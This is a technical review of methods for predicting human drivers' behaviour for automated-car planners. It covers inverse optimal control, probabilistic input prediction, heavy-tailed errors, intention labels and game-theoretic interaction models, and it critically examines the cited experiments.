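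### Recovering what the driver is trying to achieve

Inverse model predictive control goes a step further and tries to recover what a driver cares about. Ordinary model predictive control starts from a cost function, a formula that penalises things such as harsh braking or a short gap, and finds the inputs with the lowest total cost. The inverse method starts from recorded driving and looks for the cost function that would have produced it. For car-following, the cost can take the form

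$$J = \sum_t \sum_j w_j\,\bigl(y_j(t) - r_j\bigr)^2$$

where each yⱼ is a quantity the driver may care about, rⱼ is the value she prefers, and wⱼ is how much it matters to her. Candidates include speed, acceleration, the gap, the speed difference from the car ahead, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes.

The search has two levels. The inner level computes how a driver with the guessed weights and preferred values would drive for the next ten seconds. The outer level compares this with what the observed driver did and adjusts the guess. To decide which quantities belong in the formula, the method can test each one alone, rank them by prediction error, and add them one at a time until the error stops falling.

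In a simulator test of this approach, three people followed an automated car on a mild highway drive, an aggressive motorway drive and a stop-and-go city drive. Each driver got a separate cost function, learned from a single highway drive. The baselines were an Intelligent Driver Model fitted to the same driver and a small neural network that predicted acceleration from the two speeds and the gap. These are the average speed errors for the third driver:

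| Drive and time ahead | Inverse method | Intelligent Driver Model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 1 s | 0.99 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
| Highway, 10 s | 1.79 m/s | 2.21 m/s | 2.23 m/s |
| City, 1 s | 2.17 m/s | 0.91 m/s | 4.85 m/s |
| City, 10 s | 2.73 m/s | 3.71 m/s | 15.87 m/s |

The city drive was new to all three methods. The neural network failed on it, while the two methods that contain some theory of the driver got only moderately worse. Supporters of the view would expect such a result if habits carry over to new situations. But the inverse method was more accurate than the older, simpler formula only when predicting further ahead. At one second, the formula was more accurate, and a planner that replans every tenth of a second relies heavily on that first second.

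The evidence is also thin. The inverse method learned different cost functions for the other two drivers, but its published average errors for them match on every drive, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

A recovered preference may not be something the driver wants, either. When speed was the only quantity in the formula, the best-fitting preferred speed for the third driver was 84 m/s, or about 300 km/h. The number had to be that large to make the simulated driver accelerate as hard as he did, even though he didn't want to drive that fast. Preferences found this way can be useful for prediction, but they shouldn't be read as a description of the person.

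Inverse methods usually work on complete recordings and assume that the goal stays the same. *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the goal during the motion and allows it to change. The method keeps a short window of recent observations. Starting from the oldest one, it calculates the best path to its current estimate of the goal and checks where that path would have put the vehicle by now. It then uses the difference between that position and the vehicle's actual position to correct its estimates of the goal, the cost weights and the vehicle's physical properties. Old observations drop out of the window, so an abandoned goal soon stops influencing the estimate.

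They tested it on a quadrotor drone. In simulations, whenever the drone switched goals, the error jumped and then fell quickly, while the same method without the window failed to settle on the new goals. In a real flight around a no-fly zone, each update took 92 milliseconds on average, just within the 100 milliseconds between measurements. After 35 steps, the method had identified the drone's general direction but not its destination. It found the right area only around step 60, when the drone began its second turn.

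A driver is harder to predict than the drone, because the drone's software minimises a cost whose form the researchers knew, while a driver may not be minimising any well-defined cost. Zhou and colleagues also point out that if the cost weights are unknown, different goals can produce the same path, as when a car slows down before a junction.

### Predicting a range of accelerations

Even a driver with known habits doesn't respond the same way every time, so a single predicted acceleration can be misleading, just as a single predicted path can. For example, a driver behind a slow lorry might brake or pull out, but the average of the two may be a constant speed, which would take the driver into the lorry.

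A mixture density network therefore predicts a probability distribution over inputs. Leung, Schmerling and Pavone, in *Distributional Prediction of Human Driving Behaviours using Mixture Density Networks*, write it as a weighted sum of bell curves:

$$p(u \mid x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k(x)\; \mathcal{N}\bigl(u;\, \mu_k(x), \sigma_k(x)\bigr)$$

Here u is the pair of control inputs, steering and acceleration, and x describes how the car and its nearest neighbours moved over the last second. For each situation the network outputs the centre μ, width σ and weight π of every bell curve, and the weights add up to one. One curve can represent braking and another pulling out.

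The researchers trained the network on 45 minutes of NGSIM traffic from the US-101 freeway. Most drivers go straight at a nearly constant speed most of the time, so a network can do well by always predicting that. To counter this, the researchers gave extra weight to moments of strong steering or acceleration. They judged the results by eye on two cars approaching a traffic jam and gave no error figures. With the three nearest vehicles as input, the network predicted the general course of the steering but predicted acceleration poorly. With six, its acceleration predictions improved considerably, probably because it could take account of cars further ahead, but its steering predictions got worse for one of the two cars.

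A Gaussian process is another way to get a range. It stores past situations together with how far a simpler model was off in each, and predicts a correction by averaging over the stored situations most like the present one. A common measure of likeness is

$$k = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-d^2/2}$$

where d is the distance between two situations, such as two pairs of speeds, on a scale learned from the data, and σ_f² sets the overall size of the corrections. If no stored situation is close, the prediction becomes more uncertain. A planner can use this, because the method itself indicates where it lacks experience.

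*Enhancing Safety in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Pant and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process to correct a formula that predicts a driver's speed from the recent speeds of the driver's car and the car ahead. Six drivers followed an automated car along 850 m of test track in Ontario in a simulated traffic jam. The correction lowered the typical speed error from 1.08 to 0.69 m/s on two test drives. The automated car's controller adds a safety margin that grows with the prediction's uncertainty. For example, if the typical position error is 2 m, the car needs about 3.3 m of extra space to have a 95% chance of keeping the required gap.

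The 36% improvement is partly due to a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues had fitted the uncorrected formula to three people who were solving algebra problems while driving in a simulator. Much of the correction may reflect the difference between distracted drivers in a simulator and attentive drivers on a track. The training data also included other drives by the test drivers, so the results don't show how well the method predicts new drivers.

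Driver models don't always beat much simpler guesses. Okamoto and Tsiotras, in *A Comparative Study of Data-Driven Human Driver Lateral Control Models*, predicted the torque a driver would apply to the steering wheel a fifth of a second later, using measurements from inside the car that included the torque a moment earlier. One of their baselines assumed that the torque would stay the same, and the other extended its latest change in a straight line. On data from a simulated driver, a Gaussian process had only about a third of the baselines' error. On data from a real person in a driving simulator, it did no better than the baselines, and only a small neural network, out of the four learning methods compared, clearly beat them. To find out why, the researchers fitted a driver model to the real person's data and used it to generate smooth, consistent driving. Two of the methods that had failed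 on the real person then worked well. The researchers suspect that people are hard to predict because they drive inconsistently.

### Rare, large errors

How often very large errors occur also matters more for safety than the average error. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this using recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. They trained a network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with the standard deviation (typical size) of the prediction error. They then divided each actual error by the predicted standard deviation. If the errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, fewer than one in a million would be more than five times its size.

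Large errors turned out to be far more common. On average over the datasets, the bell curve underestimated their frequency by a factor of about 71,000. The researchers found that a different formula, which they call a shifted power law, fits much better:

$$P(\text{error} > s) = \left(1 + \frac{s}{c}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here s is the size of the error in expected standard deviations, c is a positive scale and k is negative. Large errors are rarer when k is closer to zero. With c fixed at 5, k averaged −0.21 for human drivers, which gives 2 to the power of −4.8, or 3.7%, for errors beyond five standard deviations.

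That figure is surprisingly high. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more standard deviations from its average, so the network probably underestimated the size of its errors. The fitted formula has a standard deviation of about 2.2, rather than the 1 implied by the network's estimates. A bell curve widened to 2.2 would put about 2.2% of errors beyond five, so most of the factor of 71,000 comes from this underestimate. Further out, the shape of the distribution matters much more. Beyond 15, the power law gives about one error in 700, while the widened bell curve gives fewer than one in a hundred billion.

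A planner that uses predicted accelerations has to check that the predicted uncertainties are wide enough, and also allow for rare events, such as hard braking, whose chance a normal distribution underestimates. Hard braking is also the input that a following car most needs to anticipate.

### Turning inputs into positions

A planner still needs positions, so a network that predicts control inputs must convert them. A kinematic output layer does this with a vehicle model, such as the bicycle model, at the end of the network. The earlier layers output an acceleration and a curvature for each time step, and the vehicle model uses them to calculate the car's next speed, heading and position, which become the starting point for the next step. Designers can limit the acceleration and curvature to values that a car can reach, which rules out sideways jumps and impossibly tight turns. These limits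 don't guarantee a sensible forecast, because a car can physically reverse into traffic or stop for no reason.

The network can be trained without measurements of the driver's inputs. Its predicted positions are compared with the recorded ones, and because the same equations involve only simple arithmetic, training can work backwards through them to calculate how each acceleration and curvature should have been different. The drawback is that training rewards any inputs that lead to the right positions. After one second, a car that alternates between accelerating and braking at 2 m/s² every tenth of a second is only about 10 cm from one that holds its speed, so position errors provide little information about which the driver did.

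Chen and colleagues trained their network on accelerations, but their traffic simulation converts inputs to positions in the same step-by-step way. Every 0.2 seconds, it draws an acceleration for each vehicle from the predicted distribution, moves the vehicle, and uses the new scene for the next prediction. Simulated human drivers modelled on German motorway traffic had no crashes in 35.3 million miles when their errors were drawn from the bell curve. When the errors were drawn from the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality.

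The result is encouraging because the researchers didn't adjust the model to match real crash rates. But the comparison used the narrow bell curve, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the power law's shape. The simulation could also produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons, because it draws a new acceleration every 0.2 seconds, while a real driver who looks at her phone makes the same mistake for several seconds.

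### Are intention labels arbitrary?

To train a network to predict intentions, researchers need examples labelled with the correct intention. Because nobody asked the drivers what they intended, researchers derive the labels from the recorded motion using their own rules. Critics object that such a label describes what the car did, which may differ from what the driver intended.

The driver of one of the two cars that Leung and colleagues examined approached a traffic jam and began to change lane, but the jam cleared and she stayed in her lane. Zhang and colleagues count a sequence as a lane change only if the car crosses the lane line, so they would label this one as lane keeping, which would misstate her intention for several seconds. Their sequences also start at arbitrary times, because a new one begins whenever the set of neighbouring cars changes, regardless of when the driver decides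 what to do.

Labels could still be useful for prediction, and Raskoti, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *MIAT*, provide a test. Their forecaster estimates the probabilities of six manoeuvres (keeping lane, moving left, moving right, accelerating, slowing and holding speed) and uses them to predict positions. In training it minimises the position error plus λ times the error in recognising the manoeuvre. If the labels were meaningless, a larger λ should only distract the network. These are its typical position errors on NGSIM:

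| Weight on manoeuvres (λ) | 1 s ahead | 3 s ahead | 5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 1.65 m | 3.61 m |
| 10 | 0.42 m | 1.71 m | 3.69 m |
| 50 | 0.42 m | 1.62 m | 3.42 m |
| 80 | 0.43 m | 1.68 m | 3.51 m |
| 200 | 0.44 m | 1.58 m | 3.26 m |

A very large weight reduced the error at five seconds by almost 10% but slightly increased the error at one second. This makes sense, since a car's current motion largely determines where it will be in one second, while the choice of lane matters more after five. The labels therefore contain useful information. But increasing the weight didn't always help, as a weight of 10 was worse than 1, and 80 was worse than 50. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

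The result also gives less support to the second view than it seems to. Raskoti and colleagues computed the manoeuvre labels from the same recordings as the positions, so the positions already contained the information, as they did for the driver profiles that Liao and colleagues added. The labels help by training the network to distinguish coarse differences, such as left or right, that position error alone doesn't emphasise. A supporter of position forecasting could accept this and treat the labels as a training aid.

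Another reply is to represent intentions as continuous quantities instead of categories. Desired headway is one such quantity, and Zhou and colleagues treat the goal as any point in a continuous space. Neither approach needs a rule for when a lane change begins, but both need a good model of how a driver with a given desired headway or goal behaves, which methods that use labels do not need.

### Do small input errors add up?

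The other common objection is that input errors accumulate. If a predicted acceleration is off by a constant 0.3 m/s², the position error is ½ × 0.3 × t², or 0.15 m after one second, 0.6 m after two and 3.75 m after five. The predicted position is even more sensitive to steering errors. At 20 m/s, a constant curvature error of 0.001 per metre shifts it 5 m to the side after five seconds, more than the width of a lane.

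Acceleration errors matter more when they persist. If the acceleration error is random and changes every tenth of a second, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical position error after five seconds is about 0.6 m. Misjudging a driver's habits is worse than failing to predict her small corrections, because it biases every step of the prediction in the same direction.

Prediction errors can accumulate severely, as they did for the neural network in the simulator test. It had learned only to match the driver's acceleration at each moment. On the unfamiliar city drive, its errors led it into situations less and less like its training data, and its average speed error rose from 4.85 m/s after one second to 15.87 m/s after ten.

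The Intelligent Driver Model limits this growth through feedback. If it predicts too much acceleration, the predicted gap shrinks, and the formula then slows the predicted car. If a planner mistakes the driver who wants a 1.5-second gap for the one who accepts 0.8 seconds, the error grows quickly at first. But both drivers end up at the speed of the car ahead, one about 36 m behind it and the other about 20 m, so the error levels off at 16 m. That is still large, but it doesn't keep growing with the square of the time. Lane-keeping models have similar feedback for steering, which brings the predicted car back to the middle of the lane.

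This protection lasts only while the driver is doing what the model assumes. If she is leaving the lane, a lane-keeping model will keep steering the predicted car back into it, and a car-following model will keep reacting to a vehicle she is about to overtake. A planner that predicts inputs must therefore also recognise the manoeuvre, and the predicted inputs can be badly wrong until it does.

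## The view that the other driver responds to the automated car

Suppose an automated car is waiting on a slip road to join slow, dense traffic. Cars pass 1.5 seconds apart, and the planner needs a three-second gap to join without making anybody slow down. It forecasts that every driver will keep the same speed. Every driver does so while the automated car waits, so the forecasts are accurate, but no large enough gap opens and the car never joins.

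The planner is wrong only about what would happen if its own car edged forward, because another driver might then make room. Comparing its forecasts with a recording wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the car waited in the recording. Supporters of this view therefore want each prediction to depend on what the automated car is about to do. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) criticise the usual "pipeline", in which the planner receives other cars' predicted paths as obstacles that it can't influence. They connect it to the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops because it doesn't expect anyone to step aside.

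### Planning with the driver's response

If the driver responds to the car's plan, the planner has to solve one problem inside another. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, writes the inner problem as the driver's choice of control inputs and the outer one as the car's:

$$u_H^*(u_A) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_A, u_H), \qquad u_A^* = \arg\max_{u_A} R_A\bigl(x_0, u_A, u_H^*(u_A)\bigr)$$

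Here x₀ is the present situation, and u_A and u_H are the inputs of the automated car and the human driver over the next few moments. R_A and R_H are their rewards, which measure how well things go for each. The driver responds to the car's plan with the inputs that maximize R_H, and the car picks the plan that maximizes R_A given how she will respond.

To improve a plan step by step, the planner needs to know how a small change in it would alter the driver's response. At her best response, the derivative of her reward with respect to her own input is zero, and it must still be zero after she has adjusted to a slightly different plan. Differentiating that condition gives

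$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_A} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_A}$$

For example, suppose the car cuts in, and the driver behind would have to brake at *p* m/s² to restore her usual gap. If she dislikes braking and a short gap equally, her reward for braking at *b* might be −*b*² − (*b* − *p*)². The second derivative with respect to *b* is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives 0.5. For every extra 1 m/s² of braking needed to restore her gap, the planner predicts that she will brake 0.5 m/s² harder. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle in effect sets this number to zero.

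The planner also needs the other driver's reward function. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes it as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to lane boundaries and to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from people's driving in a simulator. Like inverse model predictive control, it searches for the goals that best explain recorded behaviour.

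Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. The main alternative is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes a planner for a three-lane highway that uses both. Sadigh chose the leader-follower form because equilibria take too long to compute, because there may be several with no clear way to choose among them, and because people don't solve games when they drive. This form relies on the strong assumption that the driver can tell what the car will do over the whole planning period. Sadigh defends the assumption for short periods and accepts that the model would fail if the driver tried to obstruct the car.

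### The 2016 experiments

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) tested whether such a planner could change how people drive. Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simulator that showed the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car was rewarded for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the other conditions, the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver.

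When the automated car was rewarded for slowing the human driver down, it merged in front of her. When it was rewarded for making her change lanes, it blocked two lanes so that she moved to the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that she would go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. All three had the intended effect, and the differences from the control condition were statistically significant.

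The experiments showed that a planner can find ways to influence drivers, but they are weaker evidence that it predicts drivers well. Almost anyone brakes when a car pulls in front of them, so even a crude driver model would have predicted the direction of their response. The drivers' speeds also differed from those of a simulated driver who matched the model exactly. The planner faced only one driver at a time, which Sadigh calls an even bigger limitation than the simple simulator, because it isn't clear how to formulate the problem when several drivers are reacting to each other as well.

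The same group then used the car's influence on drivers to learn about them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had the automated car nudge into a driver's lane to test her driving style. In the earlier Intelligent Driver Model example, the accelerations of the two drivers with different preferred headways differed more than twice as much at a gap of 20 m as at 30 m, so a nudge that shrinks the gap makes the drivers easier to tell apart. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that probing drivers in this way worked significantly better than only watching them, and also made the car more efficient. The car learned, for example, to inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go.

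### Feedback games

Fisac and colleagues object that the 2016 planner makes the pipeline's mistake in reverse. It treats the car's plan as fixed and predicts that the driver will adapt to it, although she can't see it.

In a feedback game, the driver knows only the current situation and what the car is doing now, and the driver and the car can each change their action at every step. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards, dividing the next five seconds into ten steps and starting with the last. For every combination of positions and speeds, the program works out how the driver would respond to each possible action of the car, and which action is then best for the car. It repeats this for the step before, using the results it has just found, until it reaches the present.

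The driver in the calculation is "noisily rational". She usually picks the better option but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(a_H) \propto e^{\beta Q_H(a_H)}$$

Q_H is the value to her of action a_H, including its later consequences. β represents the planner's confidence in the model. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably she picks the best action.

The main drawback is computing time. A grid of only three quantities (the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the automated car's position across the road) has about 74,000 combinations. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve a simplified game in advance and store the results in a table. A second planner, which uses a more detailed vehicle model but plans only half a second ahead, uses the table to estimate which positions are likely to lead to good outcomes. Computing time grows exponentially with the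 number of vehicles, so the method handles only one human driver.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the short-range planner alone braked and stayed behind a slower car, while the combined planner overtook it. The short-range planner still failed to overtake when the researchers let it look two seconds ahead, so a longer horizon alone does not explain the difference. Against a simulated driver who held 24 m/s, it had to brake abruptly because it predicted at every step that she would accelerate out of its way. The researchers also added the 2016 response formula to the short-range part of the combined planner. In a difficult merge, the car then began to move over before it had passed the other car, and the two collided.

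The feedback planner could also drive aggressively. One version drove up close behind the slower car to press its driver to change lanes, and overtook only if the driver stayed in the lane. Fisac and colleagues reply that this behaviour depends on the objective the designers choose, which can penalise making other drivers manoeuvre abruptly. All the drivers in these tests were simulated, so the results compare the planners' assumptions but do not show which is closest to how people drive.

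### Going or waiting

The danger of expecting too much from other drivers is clear in the simplest version of the choice. Suppose a collision costs 100, waiting costs 1, and going costs nothing if the other driver yields. If she yields with probability *p* when the car goes, the expected cost of going is 100(1 − p). Going is better than waiting only if

$$100(1-p) < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.99$$

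If the planner estimates p at 99.5% when it is really 95%, it calculates an expected cost of 0.5 and goes. The true expected cost is 5, which is 4 more than the cost of waiting. If it instead estimates p at 95% when it is really 99.5%, it waits and loses only 0.5, an eighth of the loss from overconfidence.

A small change in a driver model can change whether the automated car goes or waits. In the noisily rational model with two options, the probability that the driver yields is p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much better yielding is for the driver than not yielding. If Δ is 5, p is 99.3% when β is 1 and 98.2% when β is 0.8, so a car that requires a probability between those two values goes in the first case and waits in the second. Fisac and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their overtaking test, where the car overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3.

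Justifying the decision to go also takes a lot of evidence that the other driver will yield. Even if every driver in a series of similar encounters had yielded, it would take 299 encounters to show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of drivers yield. A real crash is far worse than 100 short waits, so the probability of yielding would have to be even higher than 99% to justify going.

Waiting each time doesn't solve the problem either, because the losses add up. If every driver would yield with probability 95%, a planner that considers one driver at a time will wait for each of them. After five drivers, it has lost as much as it would have by going at the start, and the car is still on the slip road.

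Edging forward is a way out, because the driver's response provides information before the car commits itself. Suppose 90% of drivers would yield, and edging forward costs 0.2. Of those who would yield, 80% visibly slow down when the car edges forward, but only 0.5% of the others do. If the driver slows, the probability that she will yield rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.005} \approx 0.9993$$

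and the car can go. If she doesn't slow, it waits. The expected cost of this strategy is about 0.53, compared with 1 for waiting and 10 for going straight away. A planner that ignores responses would see no reason to edge forward, since on its assumptions nobody would react.

The benefit depends on interpreting the response correctly. If 10% of the drivers who won't yield also slow down, perhaps because of traffic ahead, the probability that a driver who slows will yield is only 98.6%, and the car should still wait.

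### Social preferences

One way to improve the estimate for a particular driver is to ask how much she cares about other people's interests. Psychologists call this social value orientation. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario*, build it into the driver's reward:

$$R = \theta_1 r_{\text{self}} + \theta_2 r_{\text{other}}$$

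They use four types of driver. Suppose that making room costs a driver 1 in lost time and saves the merging driver 3. The formula then predicts the following:

| Type | θ₁ | θ₂ | Reward for making room | Makes room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Prosocial | ½ | ½ | 1 | Yes |
| Egoistic | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Competitive | ½ | −½ | −2 | No |

The personal reward has its own weights for keeping a safe headway, saving time and avoiding effort. A Bayesian filter uses the driver's observed actions to update the probability of each combination of type and weights. But different combinations can predict the same behaviour. For example, an egoistic driver who is in no hurry and likes a long headway may make as much room as a prosocial one.

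Li and colleagues tested their planner on 75 merges recorded on a German highway. They replaced each merging car with a simulated one controlled by the planner, and it merged without a collision every time. But the recorded traffic couldn't react to the simulated car, and any driver who had made room for the original car made the same room for its replacement. The planner also doesn't predict how drivers will react to its actions, which they acknowledge and attribute to the computing that a game-theoretic model would require. It uses social preferences to predict what drivers will do regardless of its actions, so the test provides little evidence about whether planners should model responses.

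### A tree of driver choices

A scenario tree handles responses more directly. It starts at the present and splits wherever the other driver might choose differently. As in *CogDrive*, the first part of the plan is the same for all branches, and the rest differs from branch to branch. In *Interaction-aware Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2022), however, the probability of each branch depends on where the automated car will be when the tree splits.

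In Wang and colleagues' lane-change example, the driver behind in the next lane can either brake or speed up towards the speed limit. A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning measurements into probabilities, estimates how likely she is to brake from the two cars' relative position, speed and heading. The automated car updates this estimate as it observes her. Its planner minimises an objective function averaged over the tree of possible scenarios, while keeping the estimated chance of a collision at each step below 5%. If the driver could choose at each of the plan's 20 steps, there would be about a million scenarios. Wang and colleagues let her choose only every half-second and stop branching after about a second, which leaves eight scenarios.

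They ran 50 simulations for each of seven assumptions about the driver. A lower cost means the car reached its lane and speed with less delay and effort.

| Assumed chance that the driver brakes | Merged ahead | Merged behind | Ran out of time | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on both cars, learned from other drivers and updated | 31 | 11 | 8 | 139.5 |
| Depends on both cars, learned from this driver only | 34 | 5 | 11 | 154.3 |
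| Depends on both cars, learned from other drivers only | 25 | 14 | 11 | 157.1 |
| This driver's average so far | 34 | 5 | 11 | 154.9 |
| 50% | 33 | 5 | 12 | 167.9 |
| 0% | 25 | 16 | 9 | 159.5 |
| 100% | 33 | 1 | 16 | 186.9 |

None of the runs ended in a collision. The planner that assumed the driver would always brake had the highest cost and the most time-outs, probably because the car kept trying to get ahead of drivers who wouldn't let it. The planner that combined data from other drivers with updates from the present driver did best. But when the planner had only the present driver to learn from, letting the probability depend on the two cars' movements hardly helped. The mean cost was 154.3, compared with 154.9 for a planner that used her average so far and ignored how its own plan might affect her. Much of the benefit in this test therefore came from knowing the driver. The simulated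 drivers also followed a simple braking rule that the regression could represent well.

### The objection that drivers are neither rational nor silent

In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) object to how game-theoretic models portray drivers. Most of these models assume that each driver calculates the best available action and that drivers don't communicate. They argue that real drivers constantly communicate through how they move, and that they influence each other. A planner that predicts only how a human driver will respond to the automated car leaves out the driver's attempts to influence the car.

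Their alternative, the Communication-Enabled Interaction model, describes both drivers at once. It has four parts.

**Plan.** Each driver plans to hold one constant acceleration for the next six seconds. She chooses it to stay close to her preferred speed v_d without accelerating or braking much, by minimising

$$c = \sum_t (v_t - v_d)^2 + a_t^2$$

This cost function doesn't include collisions. The driver follows her plan, with a small random error in her pedal input, until something makes her change it.

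**Communication.** Each driver sees the other car's position, speed and acceleration, but judges its speed imperfectly. Her estimate moves gradually towards the true value, with random errors. In the model, these errors are why the same person sometimes brakes and sometimes accelerates in the same situation.

**Belief.** From what she sees, each driver forms a range of expected positions for the other car. Its centre at time *t* from now, and the uncertainty about the other driver's acceleration, are

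$$\mu_t = p_0 + v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_a t^2, \qquad \sigma_a^2 = \left(\frac{a_c}{3}\right)^2 + \operatorname{var}(M_a)$$

where p₀ and v₀ are the other car's position and perceived speed, and μ_a is its average acceleration over the last four seconds. M_a is the list of accelerations she remembers from that time, and a_c is the largest comfortable acceleration, 1 m/s². If the other driver has held a steady acceleration, σ_a is 0.33 m/s². If he has switched between accelerating and braking at 1 m/s², it is about 1.05 m/s², so inconsistent driving makes his future position roughly three times as uncertain. The belief also includes a wider spread of positions, to allow for surprises such as emergency braking.

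Each driver compares her plan with her belief and estimates the probability of a collision. If it rises above her upper threshold, she makes a new plan with a much lower risk. If it stays below her lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, she treats the conflict as over and returns towards her preferred speed. If no safe plan exists, the driver behind brakes fully and the driver ahead accelerates fully.

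The upper threshold is

$$\rho_u = \theta_u + 0.003\,\Delta p + 0.018\,\Delta v - 0.006\,\Delta p\,\Delta v$$

where θ_u is personal to the driver, Δp is how many metres she is ahead, and Δv is how much faster she is travelling, in m/s. At equal speeds, a driver who is 4 m ahead tolerates a risk 0.012 higher than she would if the cars were level, which reflects the custom that the car behind should give way. Differences between people are much larger, with θ_u ranging from 0.488 to 0.736.

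These thresholds explain how two drivers can settle a conflict without either working out what the other wants. In one pair, the left driver's upper threshold was 0.488 and the right driver's was 0.631. As the perceived risk rose, the left driver usually reached her threshold first and changed speed. The risk then fell before the right driver needed to act.

### How well the model matches people

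Siebinga and colleagues compared the model with nine pairs of people who met at a simplified merge in a coupled driving simulator, where they could accelerate and brake but not steer. They simulated the same 990 encounters. The model reproduced the drivers' habit of holding one pedal input for a while and then switching to another, as well as the unequal effort within pairs. These are the main comparisons:

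| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a collision | 28 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Average gap at the merge, without collisions | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Effect of a head start on who merges first | More likely to go first | More likely to go first |
| Effect of a higher initial speed on who merges first | Less likely to go first | Less likely to go first, but a weaker effect |

On average, the largest change from a driver's initial speed was 0.31 m/s greater in the model than in the human data. This was partly because in a few encounters both simulated drivers braked and one came to a complete stop, which never happened with people. The model also reproduced average gaps more accurately than the gaps for particular pairs of drivers and starting conditions. In those individual cases, it tended to make small gaps too large and large gaps too small.

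The model matches the drivers partly because the researchers set its thresholds from the same people's driving and tuned several other values by hand. The results therefore don't show how well it would predict a new driver. But the researchers fitted the thresholds only to each driver's change of speed in the first second after gaining control. The gaps and the merging order depended on what happened afterwards, so it is impressive that the model got them nearly right.

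The researchers did not run a game-theoretic model on the same encounters, and one might have fitted as well. Their result shows only that drivers don't need to be rational strategists to behave as they did. The drivers in their model still optimise an objective, but only now and then, and without considering the other person's goals.

Using the model in a planner would be difficult. A driver's threshold is hard to infer from her behavior, because her response shows only that the risk has crossed it. How hard she brakes doesn't indicate how high the threshold was. Siebinga and colleagues had data from 110 encounters per driver, while an automated car at a merge usually has one. They also left out steering, turn signals and right-of-way rules, all of which matter at a real merge.

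### How other drivers experience these planners

Researchers usually judge planners of this kind by collisions, speed and completed manoeuvres. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) argue that these measures leave out the people the planners interact with. They propose also measuring how safe other drivers feel, how they interpret the car's behaviour, and how much effort they need to deal with it.

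The researchers tried this on a version of the 2016 planner. Twenty people wore virtual-reality headsets and drove in pairs at a highway merge, 40 times each. The researchers told participants they would meet only each other, but in half the encounters the other vehicle was automated. Participants pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt, and the headsets tracked where they looked.

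The planner did reasonably well by the usual measures. The merging order was close to that between two human drivers. Collisions occurred in about 3% of encounters with the automated car and 1% of those between human drivers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 14 collisions in total are too few to rule out a real increase in risk.

The participants' experience was clearly worse. They spent more time watching the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as unpredictable. One called them "aggressive, reckless", and another complained that the green car, which was automated, couldn't decide whether to accelerate or stop.

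Modelling responses may not have caused these complaints. Scarì and colleagues compared their planner with human drivers but not with a planner that ignored responses, and such a planner might have annoyed people more. They had also retuned their planner for a new simulator, where small network delays may have affected the cars' movements and the lack of mirrors made other vehicles harder to watch.

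The participants also changed how they drove once they recognised the automated cars. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get in front, while seven became more cautious and kept their distance or let the car go first. A planner that had learned from people's earlier responses would therefore have predicted too much caution from the first group and too little from the second.

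## The view that the planner should allow for every input a driver may reasonably make

Such changes in drivers' behaviour are hard to predict, so supporters of the fourth view argue that safety shouldn't depend on guessing what a driver will do. They want the planner to set bounds on drivers' pedal and steering inputs and choose only plans that stay safe for every input within those bounds.

The main argument for this view is that rare actions cause crashes, and there is little data about them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident at about one per million hours of human driving. At that rate, the 447,000 hours of driving that Baniodeh and colleagues used to train their forecasters would contain fewer than one fatal accident on average.

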